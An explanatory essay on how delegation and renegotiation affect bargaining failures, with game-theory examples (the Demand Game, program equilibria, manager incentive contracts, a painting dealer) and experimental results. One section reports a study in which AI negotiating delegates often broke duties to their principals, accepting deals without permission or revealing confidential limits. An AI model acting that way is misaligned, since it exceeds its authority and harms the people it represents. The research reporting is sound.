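# Delegation and Renegotiation in Bargaining: When They Leave Every Party Better Off

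## Why bargaining fails between parties who would both prefer a deal

Bargaining is the process by which parties with partly conflicting interests settle who gets what. Usually they reach an agreement that suits all of them better than a fight. Sometimes they end up in a strike, a lawsuit or a war, even though every party could see in advance that a deal would have been better. Economists and, more recently, computer scientists have studied two changes to bargaining that might reduce this waste. One is delegation, in which a party has someone else negotiate for it. The other is renegotiation, in which the parties reopen a bad result before they carry it out. Whether either change helps depends on why bargaining fails, as a very small game can show.

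### Two countries and a desert

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, with a sparsely populated desert between them. Neither country cared about the desert until geologists found oil there. Each government can now send its army to claim the territory, or it can hold back and defend only what it already has. If both send armies, they fight a devastating war. This is the Demand Game, and its core looks like this:

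| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are payoffs, which measure how good each outcome is for each country, with Aliceland's payoff first. (The full game gives each country two more actions, in which it raises no army.)

Some games are easy to solve because one action strictly dominates another, meaning it gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does, so nobody has a reason to pick the dominated one. The core can leave out the full game's two extra actions because they are dominated in this way. Neither of the remaining actions dominates the other, since Aliceland does better to demand if Bobbesia refrains (2 against 1) but to refrain if Bobbesia demands (0 against −3).

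A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. The table has two. In one, Aliceland demands and Bobbesia refrains; in the other, the roles are reversed. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, since either country could raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by sending its army. War is not one either, since either country could raise its payoff from −3 to 0 by staying home. Each country prefers the equilibrium in which it gets the oil.

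A Pareto improvement is a change that makes nobody worse off, and it is strict if it also makes at least one party better off. Every peaceful cell in the table is a strict Pareto improvement on war. But no peaceful cell is a Pareto improvement on another, because any move between them takes from one country what it gives to the other. The peaceful outcomes are therefore all efficient, meaning that no strict Pareto improvement on them is possible. Both governments want to avoid war, but they disagree about which efficient outcome to choose.

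In a third equilibrium, the countries randomise. Suppose Bobbesia demands with probability *q*. Aliceland's average payoff is −3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 − 5*q*, from demanding and 1 − *q* from refraining. These are equal when *q* = 1/4. If both countries demand with probability 1/4, neither can gain by doing anything else. War breaks out with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, and each country expects a payoff of 0.75, which is less than the 1 it would get if both refrained.

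The same calculation shows how a war can start even when neither government chooses at random. A government does best to demand if it puts the chance of a rival demand below 1/4. Suppose each government puts it at 10%. Each then expects 1.5 from demanding and 0.9 from refraining, so both send their armies and they fight. Both calculated correctly but underestimated the chance that the other would demand.

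### Why competent players cannot simply pick an equilibrium

One might think that good enough strategists would work out which equilibrium to play. The trouble is that there is no generally accepted way of doing this. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the obvious candidate: the Demand Game is symmetric, so perhaps both sides should expect the symmetric equilibrium, the one with probability 1/4. They reply that the symmetry is there only to keep the example simple, and that in many games no equilibrium stands out. (Even if the candidate were right, it would still leave a one-in-sixteen chance of war.)

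In symmetric games, it is better to toss a coin that both sides can see and give the desert to the winner. Each country then expects a payoff of 1, there is no war, and neither side gains by defying the result. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) points out that every impartial standard of fairness recommends the coin here. It defines a bargaining problem as a game with several efficient equilibria over which the parties have conflicting preferences, and shows that the standards no longer agree when the game is asymmetric. In its example, two players get nothing unless they choose the same option. One option pays the first player 4 and the second 1, and the other pays each player 2.

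- Maximising the total favours the first option (5 against 4).
- Maximising the payoff of the worse-off player favours the second (2 against 1).
- Maximising the product of the two payoffs favours a coin toss between them, which pays 3 and 1.5 on average, for a product of 4.5 against 4 for either option alone.

Fairness standards can rule out some efficient outcomes. If the choice were between payoffs of 15 and 10 and payoffs of 1 and 11, no impartial standard would favour the second pair, even though both are efficient. But the parties can still disagree about the outcomes that remain. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that even when everyone's payoffs are completely transparent, one side may hold to the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no deal, while the other holds to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each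 party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped to gain. Two negotiators who each sincerely ask for a fair share can therefore together ask for more than there is. A less sincere negotiator will usually find a respectable principle that favours its own side.

### Better afterwards, but not acceptable beforehand

Even if both countries prefer every alternative to war, one might refuse a change that makes war less bad because it fears losing bargaining power. A party can judge such a change ex post, by the outcome that actually occurred, or ex ante, before the bargaining, by its own beliefs about what will happen. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, stress that an ex post Pareto improvement does not guarantee ex ante consent.

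An adapted version of the Demand Game shows how large the gap can be. Suppose an arbitrator steps in whenever both countries demand, so that each gets 0.5 instead of −3. Neither country would ever be worse off if their choices stayed the same, but arbitration makes demanding strictly dominant. Demanding now yields 0.5 against a rival that demands, where refraining yields 0, and 2 against a rival that refrains, where refraining yields 1. Both countries therefore demand and get 0.5 each, which is less than the 0.75 they expected in the randomised equilibrium, even though that equilibrium sometimes led to war.

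A government that expected that equilibrium, and foresaw how arbitration would affect it, would refuse the arbitrator in advance, even though it would welcome one on the day both armies marched. A government that expected to back down and get nothing would accept. So consent depends on what each party thinks would happen if nobody changed the way they bargain.

### Commitments that depend on the other side's commitments

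The standard way for a party to gain an advantage in a game like this is to commit itself to a course of action so that it can no longer back down. If Aliceland irrevocably orders its army into the desert, and Bobbesia sees this in time, Bobbesia can get −3 by sending its own army or 0 by staying home. It will stay home, and Aliceland will gain the desert. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, trace the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1956 that credible commitments can force concessions. But both sides can use this strategy, and if they commit at the same time, or without knowing of each other's move, they can end up bound to incompatible positions.

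A conditional commitment, a binding promise whose content depends on what the other side has bound itself to, seems to offer a solution. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives two examples: an ordinary contract, which each signatory agrees to honour on condition that the other does too, and a shop's promise to match its competitors' prices. In a market with few sellers, price-matching promises can make the monopoly price the best choice for every seller. The sellers all gain, but their customers lose, so whether a deal benefits every party depends on who counts as a party.

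The classic demonstration uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator 1. Defecting strictly dominates, so both players defect and get 2. In the program game version, each player submits a computer program that reads the other's program and then picks an action. If both submit "cooperate if your program equals mine, otherwise defect", the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who submits anything else will face defection and get at most 2, so neither gains by switching.

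Several people found this independently. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, added a note just before printing saying that R. P. McAfee had established the result in an unpublished article of 1984. Tennenholtz, in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), supplied the general theory. The program compares texts because, as Howard explains, a program that instead tries to predict its opponent by simulating it will never finish if the opponent is doing the same. Howard wrote a short BASIC program that recognises copies of itself, and described an imaginary tournament between five players that cooperate only with their copies and five that always defect. With slightly different payoffs from those above, each self-recogniser scores 13 points and each defector 9.

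If a program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, adding a few spaces to one copy makes the two versions defect against each other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria very brittle. They study programs that run their opponents instead of comparing texts, and that therefore treat two opponents alike if they act alike.

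Even setting aside its brittleness, the same device doesn't resolve the dispute over the desert, because it can support too many outcomes. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by their own, possibly randomised, choices, provided each player gets at least the amount that the others could hold it down to. In the Demand Game that minimum is 0, since a country can always refrain. The program "refrain if your program equals mine, otherwise demand" therefore makes mutual restraint an equilibrium, but similar programs can give the desert to Aliceland, give it to Bobbesia, or sustain the wasteful payoff of 0.75 each. If the two governments submit different programs from this set, both programs punish the mismatch by demanding, and the result is war. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one cooperative outcome stands out, and a mismatch leaves the players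 with the 2 each they would have had anyway. In the Demand Game, the parties first have to agree on whose program to copy, which brings back the original dispute.

More flexible programs do not remove the problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe two AI assistants arranging a meeting for people who prefer different times. Each player suspects that the other has submitted a program that asks for its preferred time but accepts another if the opposing program never compromises. The best reply to such a program is one that never compromises, so both players submit uncompromising programs and the meeting doesn't happen.

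### Two demands for 60 per cent

Commitment can also make things worse. DiGiovanni gives an example in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems. Two AIs contest a resource, and each can create a successor locked into demanding 60% of it. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, and during that delay both lock in the demand. By the time they find out, they are bound to claims that add up to 120%.

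To avoid this, an AI could add an escape clause, demanding 60% unless the other side turns out to have made an incompatible commitment. But it may expect its rival to see the clause and respond with a high demand, knowing that the clause will trigger. Leaving the clause out can therefore be safer for each side individually.

Theory gives some reason to expect demands to be extreme as well as incompatible. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) analyses two players who divide a prize. Each can stay flexible or commit to a share at a small cost, and clashing commitments destroy the prize. If both stay flexible, they split it according to an existing status quo. In a single round, nobody commits to anything less than the whole prize. Staying flexible is better than committing to the status quo share or less. Once both players know that, any other commitment short of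 the whole prize does worse than some mixture of demanding everything and staying flexible. The result is much like the Demand Game, in that either one player takes everything while the other stays flexible, or both randomise and sometimes make clashing commitments.

Bargaining can go better when the players meet repeatedly and each division sets the precedent for the next. Pei shows that there are then equilibria in which patient players with low commitment costs ask for half in almost every round. But players may not find these equilibria, and a dispute over a desert may come up only once.

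People in laboratories also do better than the pessimistic theory suggests. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs of participants divide 12 euros, with one person making a final offer to the other. In one version, both could first make irrevocable commitments simultaneously. Most committed to a nearly even split, and in the late rounds the pairs wasted almost no money, whereas the same game without commitments stayed noticeably inefficient. Simultaneous commitments therefore don't always make bargaining fail. But these participants had an obvious division to aim at and several rounds in which to learn, and a one-off dispute between unequal parties may offer neither.

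A remedy that requires the parties to agree first on a fair division is blocked by the same disagreement that caused the trouble. Delegation and renegotiation don't require that agreement. A principal, meaning a party with a stake in the outcome, can hand the bargaining to a representative (a person, a firm or an AI system) and choose the representative's instructions with the risk of conflict in mind. Or the parties can let themselves renegotiate if the commitments they have made are about to lead to a wasteful outcome. Either change can also alter what the parties demand to begin with, as the arbitrator did, so each party has to prefer the change beforehand, when it still thinks it might win, and not just be glad of it afterwards.

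## Delegation as a way to commit, from Schelling in 1960 to AI negotiators

A principal can sometimes get a better deal by negotiating through a representative who has less freedom to make concessions. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) explained why, using the sale of a house as an example. The essay became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which fundamentally influenced the development of game theory, according to Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009).

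In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. A seller who knows the buyer's valuation won't believe him if he just says he won't go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, so he would walk away instead. If the seller knows about the bet and would rather sell for $16,000 than not sell at all, the buyer gets his price.

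A representative can commit a bargainer, as the bet does, and Schelling describes two ways to arrange this. One is to give instructions that the representative can't exceed and the principal can't quickly change. If a board of directors authorises an agent to pay at most $16,000, and the board can't meet again for several months, the agent can't offer more. The other is to pick a representative with different incentives. A private motorist who threatens to sue after an accident may be bluffing, but an insurance company has a reputation to protect in later cases, so its threat is easier to believe. *The Strategy of Conflict* also includes the example of an extortionist who sends sadists to collect.

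These devices work only if the other side finds out about them in time and hasn't already done the same thing. A seller who has already bound himself to $19,000 cannot take the buyer's $16,000, so the sale falls through even though any price in between would have suited both. Even when the device succeeds, it creates no value, and the bet just moves money from the seller to the buyer. Schelling says at the outset that he is studying the "distributional" side of bargaining, where more for one party means less for the other, and he sets aside the search for mutually profitable deals. Chlaß and Miettinen cite later theory in which commitment also typically changes only who gets what when the parties have complete information about each other.

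In the Demand Game, delegation does not settle the dispute over the desert if both sides can use it. If both governments appoint generals with irrevocable orders at the same time, each has to choose between a general who will demand and one who will refrain. The payoffs are the same as in the original table, so the governments face the same dispute when they choose their generals.

### Paying managers to sell too much

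Economists built formal models of this idea in the 1980s. John Vickers published one in 1985, followed in 1987 by Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* and a paper by Sklivas. In these models, the representatives are managers and their instructions are pay contracts.

Two firms sell the same product. Each decides how much to make, and the market price then settles at the level where customers buy everything (economists call this Cournot competition). Each firm's owner cares only about profit and hires a manager to choose the firm's output. The owners write their managers' contracts simultaneously. The managers, who know each other's contracts, then choose their outputs simultaneously.

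The manager's contract puts a weight *α* on profit and 1 − *α* on sales revenue. Since profit is revenue minus cost, the manager maximises revenue minus *α* times cost. If *α* is 0.75, the manager behaves as though each unit cost three quarters of its actual cost, and so produces more than a profit-maximiser would.

Suppose the price is 20 minus total output and each unit costs 10 to make.

**Neither owner uses a sales incentive.** If the rival makes *r* units, a firm making *q* units earns (10 − *q* − *r*)*q*, which is highest when *q* = (10 − *r*)/2. This holds for both firms when each makes 3.33 units. The price is then 13.33, and each firm earns about 11.1.

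**Only firm A's owner uses one.** B's manager still makes (10 − *q*)/2 units when A makes *q*, so for every extra unit that A makes, B makes half a unit less. A's profit is therefore (10 − *q*)*q*/2, which is highest at *q* = 5. If B makes 2.5 units, a profit-maximising manager at A would make only 3.75. But a manager with a profit weight of 0.75 will make 5, and B's manager knows this and so makes only 2.5. The price is 12.5, so A earns 12.5 and B earns 6.25.

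When both owners delegate, each owner's best weight is 1 minus a quarter of the other's, so both choose 0.8. Each firm then makes 4 units, the price falls to 12, and each earns 8.

| Who uses a sales incentive | Output of A, B | Price | Profit of A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.33, 3.33 | 13.33 | 11.1, 11.1 |
| A only | 5, 2.5 | 12.5 | 12.5, 6.25 |
| Both | 4, 4 | 12 | 8, 8 |

The owners are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. An owner whose rival pays its manager only for profit can raise its own profit from 11.1 to 12.5 by adding a sales incentive. An owner whose rival has already adopted the 0.75 contract can raise its profit from 6.25 to about 7 by adopting one too. Each owner therefore has a reason to distort its manager's incentives, and both end up with 8 instead of 11.1.

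Both owners would accept a ban on sales incentives if offered one before writing any contracts, since they earn only 8 each without it. Their customers would object, because the ban would raise the price they pay from 12 to 13.33. Fershtman and Judd consider the outcome with incentives more efficient, because customers gain more from the incentives than the owners lose.

For the result to hold, the managers must know each other's contracts, and the owners must be unable to rewrite them once the managers start to compete. The result also depends on the owners writing the contracts before they know how strong demand will be. Without that uncertainty, an owner could order the manager to make exactly 3.33 units. A manager under such an order will not cut output in response to a rival, so the rival owner gains nothing from a sales incentive, and profits of 11.1 each become an equilibrium outcome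 again. The outcome with 8 each also remains an equilibrium, but Fershtman and Judd think the owners would settle on the more profitable one. When demand is uncertain, owners want managers who can adapt to the market, but a rival's contract can then lead those managers to cut output.

The temptation shrinks as more firms enter. With ten firms in the example market, the equilibrium weight on profit would be about 0.91, and Fershtman and Judd prove that it approaches 1 as the number of firms grows.

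### Why price competition reverses the result

The harm to the owners comes from how rivals respond. When firms choose quantities, a firm's best reply to a more aggressive rival is to produce less, so each owner wants an aggressive manager. When firms sell somewhat different products and choose prices, a firm's best reply to a rival's higher price is to raise its own, so each owner wants a manager who will keep prices up. Fershtman and Judd show that the owners do this by putting a weight above 1 on profit, which amounts to a small penalty on sales.

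Suppose each firm's sales equal 20, minus twice its own price, plus the rival's price, and each unit again costs 10. If both managers maximise profit, both charge 13.33 and each firm earns about 22.2. If one owner adds the best penalty on sales, that owner's profit rises to 22.3, and the rival earns 23.0 without adding a penalty. If both owners add penalties, the firms charge about 13.64 and earn 23.1 each.

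Both owners would now accept delegation in advance, because each gets more than under the default and neither loses if only the other delegates. The customers lose this time, and Sklivas's abstract likens the firms' behaviour to collusion. The models don't support a general verdict on delegation. Whether an owner can expect to gain from it depends on whether a tougher representative makes the other side back down or fight harder, and on whether the other side can appoint one too.

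The dispute over the desert is closer to quantity competition, because a country's best reply to a rival that is sure to demand is to refrain. This makes a tough representative attractive to each government, but it is dangerous for both to appoint one.

### Contracts that everyone can see

Sales bonuses are only one kind of contract. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, studied delegation more generally, and reached a more hopeful conclusion about what it can do for the principals as a group. They assume that the contracts are common knowledge: everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. Under that condition, they show that every efficient outcome of the original game can become the unique subgame perfect equilibrium of the game played through delegates. (An equilibrium is subgame perfect if nobody's plan relies on a threat that they wouldn't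 carry out when the moment came.)

In the quantity example, the two firms can together earn at most 25, by making 5 units in total and selling them at 15 each. An equal split would give each owner 12.5, compared with 8 when both use simple sales incentives. Public contracts can therefore remove what the owners see as waste.

But the theorem covers every efficient outcome, including a split of 20 and 5, and the owner who gets 5 would rather have had the 8. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* calls such findings partial folk theorems. A folk theorem is a proof that a game can support a wide range of outcomes. Public contracts therefore have the same weakness as Tennenholtz's programs, because the parties still have to agree on which outcome to aim for.

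### Contracts that the other side cannot see

Firms don't usually publish what they pay their managers to do, and a client rarely shows the other side the instructions given to a lawyer. In the quantity example, suppose B believes that A's manager has the 0.75 contract, and therefore makes only 2.5 units. If B can't check, A's owner does better to pay the manager for profit alone. The manager then makes 3.75 units, and A earns about 14.1 instead of 12.5. B can work this out, so it won't cut its output to 2.5 units. The only outcome in which neither owner wants to change the contract in secret is the one where both managers are paid for profit alone and each firm earns 11.1.

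Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, made the general argument that hidden contracts leave a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged, and so cannot serve as commitments, if two conditions hold. It must be common knowledge that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing someone, such as getting them to work hard, and the principal and the representative must have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz shows that where these conditions fail, even hidden contracts can work as commitments.

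In the quantity example, each owner earns 11.1 if contracts are hidden and 8 if they are visible, so both would vote beforehand to keep all contracts secret. But each would also like to show its own contract to the rival, since that is how an owner gets 12.5. Schelling had noticed the same thing about public pledges: negotiators who fear that both sides will bind themselves may try to enforce an agreement on secrecy. Under price competition, both owners prefer visible contracts.

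If the other side can see that a principal has hired someone, it may learn something from that even when the contract is hidden. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) illustrates this with an ultimatum game, in which one player makes an offer and the other can only accept or reject it. A low offer, if accepted, gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1. A high offer reverses the amounts. Rejection leaves both with nothing. A responder who plays in person will accept $1, so the proposer offers $1.

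The responder can instead hire a representative under a "tough" contract, which pays only for rejecting a low offer or accepting a high one. If the proposer can see this contract, the high offer is the only sensible one. If the arrangement costs the responder $1, the responder ends up with $4 instead of $1, and the proposer with $1 instead of $5.

If the proposer can see whether the responder has hired a representative but can't see the contract, there are two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the proposer would make the low offer even to a representative, so the responder doesn't hire one. The low offer is reasonable as long as the proposer thinks the chance of a tough contract is at most 80%. In the other, the responder hires a representative, probably on tough terms, and the proposer makes a higher offer.

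Koçkesen and Ok find the second more plausible, because a party has no reason to pay a representative to accept the same low offer it could have accepted for free. If the proposer reasons this way, hiring a representative is enough to signal a tough contract. They extend the argument to a broad class of games in which the players move in turn. It applies when only one side can delegate, the cost is low, the hiring is visible and nobody renegotiates the contract afterwards. The argument is attractive, but it relies on a strong assumption that the proposer will treat an unexpected representative as evidence of careful planning and not as a mistake.

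The responder gets $3 more and the proposer gets $4 less, so this is not a joint gain. A proposer with any say in the matter would refuse to let the responder hire anyone.

### What people do when they bargain through others

Some laboratory results fit the theory badly. *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000) tested the sales-incentive model in a Cournot market of two firms, where owners chose between paying their managers for profit alone and adding a sales bonus. The theory predicts that owners will add the bonus, but they rarely did. They had good reason, because managers with different contracts did not behave as the theory predicts, so an owner couldn't count on the bonus to raise profit. The owners thus mostly avoided the outcome in the model, where both add the bonus and both earn less than if neither had.

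Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, studied how delegation affects joint gains. They wanted to explain why people who bargain face to face in the laboratory almost always find the efficient deal, while real negotiations often break down. They proposed that the difference arises because real negotiators are usually agents. In their experiments, bargaining through agents was substantially less efficient than bargaining between principals. This is the clearest experimental evidence against the idea that delegation in itself prevents breakdowns.

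Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, found that proposers in an ultimatum game get a larger share when they use a delegate, whether they have to use one or choose to. Schelling's mechanism can't explain this, because the proposer already makes a final offer and needs no help committing to it. Responders must be more willing to accept a poor offer from a delegate for some other reason. They may blame the principal less when someone else makes the offer.

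Fershtman and Gneezy found that unobserved delegation by the responder reduced the responder's share, because proposers expected the delegate to be more willing to accept a tough offer. In Koçkesen and Ok's argument, the proposer expects the delegate to be less willing. That argument may still describe very sophisticated players, but real opponents may see hiring a representative as a sign of weakness, even when the principal hopes to look tough.

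Even proposers do not always gain from delegation. In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market*, Choy, Hamman and colleagues (2015) had principals hire agents from a competitive market to make their proposals. Offers were significantly higher when principals had to use agents than when they made the offers themselves, so responders benefited. Choy and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier findings to the contracts between principals and agents and to how much power responders have to reject an offer. In an ultimatum game, changing the offer mostly transfers money from one side to the other. These experiments are therefore better evidence of which side should want delegation than of whether both sides would accept it, and which side should want it seems to depend on the details of the contract.

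### Handing the negotiation to an AI

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether delegating to AI agents makes people more or less cooperative. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) provides some early evidence from a trading game. In groups of three, 243 people traded chips of different colours, and each player had private values for the colours. On each of the game's nine turns, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two each decided whether to accept. If both accepted, one was picked at random to make the trade.

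Each group played three games, with a different form of AI help in each. The *adviser* suggested a move, which the player could change. The *coach* commented on a move that the player had drafted. The *delegate* made the move for the player, who could not veto it. Gemini 2.5 Flash powered all three, and on any turn players could choose not to use it.

Zhu and colleagues measured the share of the largest possible total gain that each group achieved. Groups without AI had averaged 0.537 in an earlier experiment. Access to the delegate was associated with an increase of 0.084, compared with 0.026 for the coach and 0.006 for the adviser. The evidence for the delegate is suggestive at best. Its p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the delegate had no effect) was 0.033 before correction for testing three kinds of help and 0.10 after. Players were also not randomly assigned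 to play with or without AI, because the groups without it came from the earlier experiment. And players had only 60 seconds for each proposal. The model took about ten of them, leaving players with an adviser or a coach less time to think.

If the gain is real, it doesn't seem to have left other players worse off. In the delegate games, people who never used the AI to make a proposal scored 0.218 on the individual version of the measure, compared with 0.201 for those who did and 0.179 for players in the earlier study. Zhu and colleagues caution that skilled bargainers may have preferred to play without the AI, which would inflate the 0.218 figure.

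The delegate could not have worked as a commitment device here, because the interface hid whether a person or an AI had made a proposal. The likelier explanation is that it found better swaps and nobody made them smaller. In the adviser games, people changed 29% of the offers they had asked the AI to suggest, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Schelling set aside this part of bargaining, the search for deals that benefit everyone. Players who failed to trade kept their chips, so the game had no equivalent of war and can't show how AI delegates would behave when both sides can threaten each other.

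When asked which form of help they would choose for another game, 44% of players picked the adviser and only 19% picked the delegate. Nobody had told them how well the AI performed, so better information might change their minds, but many also said they valued staying in control. People can reject a change that raises everyone's expected payoff if the payoffs leave out something they care about.

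A delegate also has to follow instructions if it is to commit its principal to anything, and the AI systems tested in *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) often didn't. Liu had 17 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, negotiate refunds, bills, deposits and private sales for a simulated principal. In 48% of agreements, the model had broken at least one duty to the principal, for example by accepting without the required permission or by revealing something confidential. The share of episodes in which a model revealed the worst terms its principal would accept ranged from 2% to 80% across models.

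Such a disclosure can wipe out the principal's gain. Liu wrote a simple rule-based negotiator that captured 70% of the available gain on average. When Liu added one sentence stating the principal's limit, the negotiator captured nothing, because the other side offered exactly that amount and refused to move. Liu had scripted the other side to do this, and notes that today's AI negotiators often fail to exploit such information. The tests also gave the models little or no room to reason before answering, so the results may understate what AI delegates can do.

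Schelling's buyer would have wanted the representative to state a limit, as long as it was better for the buyer than the true one. This would work against Liu's scripted opponent, provided the opponent could accept the terms. A less compliant opponent would first ask whether the limit was final. Liu's negotiators can consult their principals at any point, using only one turn, whereas Schelling's directors could not meet for months. An opponent who knows that the representative can always ask for new instructions has little reason to give in to the stated limit.

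## Renegotiation as a threat to commitment, 1988 to 2001

Instructions commit a principal only if the principal cannot change them later, and most of the economists who first modelled delegation assumed that the principal could not. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (1992) points out that contracts are unusually easy to undo. A firm that builds a large factory to deter competitors is stuck with it, but the parties to a contract can cancel it whenever they both want to. Fershtman and Judd, Sklivas and several others had ignored this possibility; the paper names only one exception, an article by Mathias Dewatripont.

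The freedom to change a contract can leave both of the people who signed it worse off if others foresee the change, even though neither has to agree to a change they dislike.

### A dealer who must not sell for less than $90

Suppose a painting is worth $40 to its owner and $100 to a buyer, who makes one final offer in whole dollars. An owner who bargains in person will accept anything above $40, so the buyer offers $41. Now suppose the owner hires a dealer on a 10% commission and forbids the dealer to accept less than $90. If the buyer knows about the contract and believes it will not be changed, the buyer offers $90. The owner gets $81 and the dealer gets $9.

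But if the buyer offers $50 anyway and the dealer obeys the contract, the owner keeps a painting worth $40 and the dealer earns nothing. If the owner and dealer lower the minimum to $50, the owner gets $45 and the dealer $5, so each gains $5. The minimum was meant to influence the buyer's offer, and once the offer has been made, it only blocks a sale that would benefit them both.

A buyer who foresees this has no reason to offer $90. If the commission stays at 10%, an offer of $45 is enough, because it leaves the owner with $40.50.

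| | Price | Owner gets | Dealer gets | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner bargains in person | $41 | $41 | – | $59 |
| Dealer, contract is final | $90 | $81 | $9 | $10 |
| Dealer, contract can change | $45 | $40.50 | $4.50 | $55 |

Once they face a low offer, the owner and the dealer both welcome the chance to rewrite their contract. Before any offer is made, however, both would give up that chance, because a contract that cannot be renegotiated pays each of them twice as much. With a renegotiable contract, the owner does slightly worse than without a dealer. The buyer prefers the contract to be renegotiable, so neither rule is a Pareto improvement on the other.

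Adding a clause that forbids changes doesn't help, since the owner and the dealer can agree to delete that clause too. Schmitz (2005), in *Should Contractual Clauses that Forbid Renegotiation Always be Enforced?*, notes that existing contract law does not let parties write a contract they can't modify, although some researchers have proposed allowing it.

The painting example illustrates a general problem. A contract can influence an outsider only if, in some situation, it makes the representative act against the joint interest of the two signatories, the principal and the representative. If that situation arises, they have a reason to change the contract. A contract is renegotiation-proof if no situation can arise in which both would prefer to change it. When renegotiation is free and both signatories know everything relevant, a renegotiation-proof contract of this simple kind gets the principal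 nothing that bargaining in person would not.

### When the signatories don't know the same things

Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, studied an established firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out of its market. The contract is meant to commit the firm to produce so much after the competitor enters that entering would be unprofitable. But once the competitor has entered, the firm and its workers can both gain by agreeing to produce less, and Dewatripont assumed that they can't rule out such a renegotiation in advance. If the firm and its workers have the same information, the competitor can therefore ignore the contract, so it does not deter entry.

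The result changes if the firm or the workers know something that the other side of the contract doesn't. They may then be unable to agree on a cut in output even when it would benefit both, because the better-informed side has a reason to misrepresent what it knows.

Gabrielsen and Roth (2004), in *Delegated bargaining and competition*, explain that a seller can make an agent bargain harder by charging the agent a high wholesale price, since the agent loses money on any sale below it. Suppose the dealer must pay the owner $89 for the painting and can keep the rest of the sale price, and the owner can't see what the buyer offers. The dealer calls the owner to say that the buyer has offered only $50, and asks to pay $45 instead.

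If the dealer is telling the truth, both would gain from the change. But the buyer may have offered $90, in which case the owner would get $45 and the dealer would pocket the other $45. If the owner refuses, the owner gets $89 if the dealer is lying and keeps a painting worth $40 if the dealer is honest, so refusing is better as long as the owner puts the chance of a $90 offer above about 10%. A buyer who expects the owner to refuse will offer $90, so the owner is right to be suspicious.

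Private information usually makes it harder for people to write good contracts, for instance when they want to share a risk. Dewatripont concluded that private information can make the signatories better off when their aim is to commit against an outsider. In *Strategic Effects of Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, Gerratana and Koçkesen later studied games in which one side moves first and the other second, and one party to a contract can't observe everything that happens while the other party plays. In *Commitment without Reputation* (2015), they show that if the opponent can see the contract, the side that moves second can get the best payoff that any renegotiation-proof strategy allows. The owner of the painting moves second, because the buyer makes the offer.

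Private information may not always be necessary for commitment to survive renegotiation. In *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games*, Polo and Tedeschi find that, in a general class of games with symmetric information, equilibria that exist when renegotiation is impossible can also be renegotiation-proof. They also find that allowing renegotiation has the same effect as hiding the contracts only in particular cases. So Dewatripont's negative result shouldn't be read as covering every contract between parties with the same information.

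### Contracts that rivals can change in secret

In the painting example, the owner changes the contract after the buyer has moved. Competing firms can also change contracts earlier, since each can announce one and secretly replace it before the managers act. If nothing else limits such changes, a firm gains no more from announcing a sales bonus than from the hidden contracts that Katz analysed, because its rival will expect it to withdraw the bonus.

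Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, asked whether a public announcement can still have an effect. In their model, two principals each have an agent who plays the game for them. The principals announce contracts publicly, but each principal and its agent can renegotiate in secret, both before and after the agent learns something about itself that the principal doesn't know, such as its costs.

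An announced contract can matter even under these conditions, because the agent can insist on it if the principal proposes a worse one. This limits what the principal can replace it with, particularly when the principal doesn't know what the agent knows. Caillaud and colleagues show that the commitment effect depends on whether a more aggressive move by one agent makes the other want to act more or less aggressively, and on whether the opponent's move directly helps or hurts the principal. Price competition and quantity competition differ in both respects, so here too a conclusion about one may not hold for the other.

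### Bargaining that stops while the contract changes

*Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation* (Bester and Sákovics, 2001) models a seller who can bargain face to face with a buyer or hire an intermediary. The intermediary can interrupt the talks with the buyer at any point to renegotiate the contract with the seller. Nothing prevents the seller and intermediary from changing the contract, but renegotiation takes time, even between people who trust each other completely. This delays the sale, and delay is costly.

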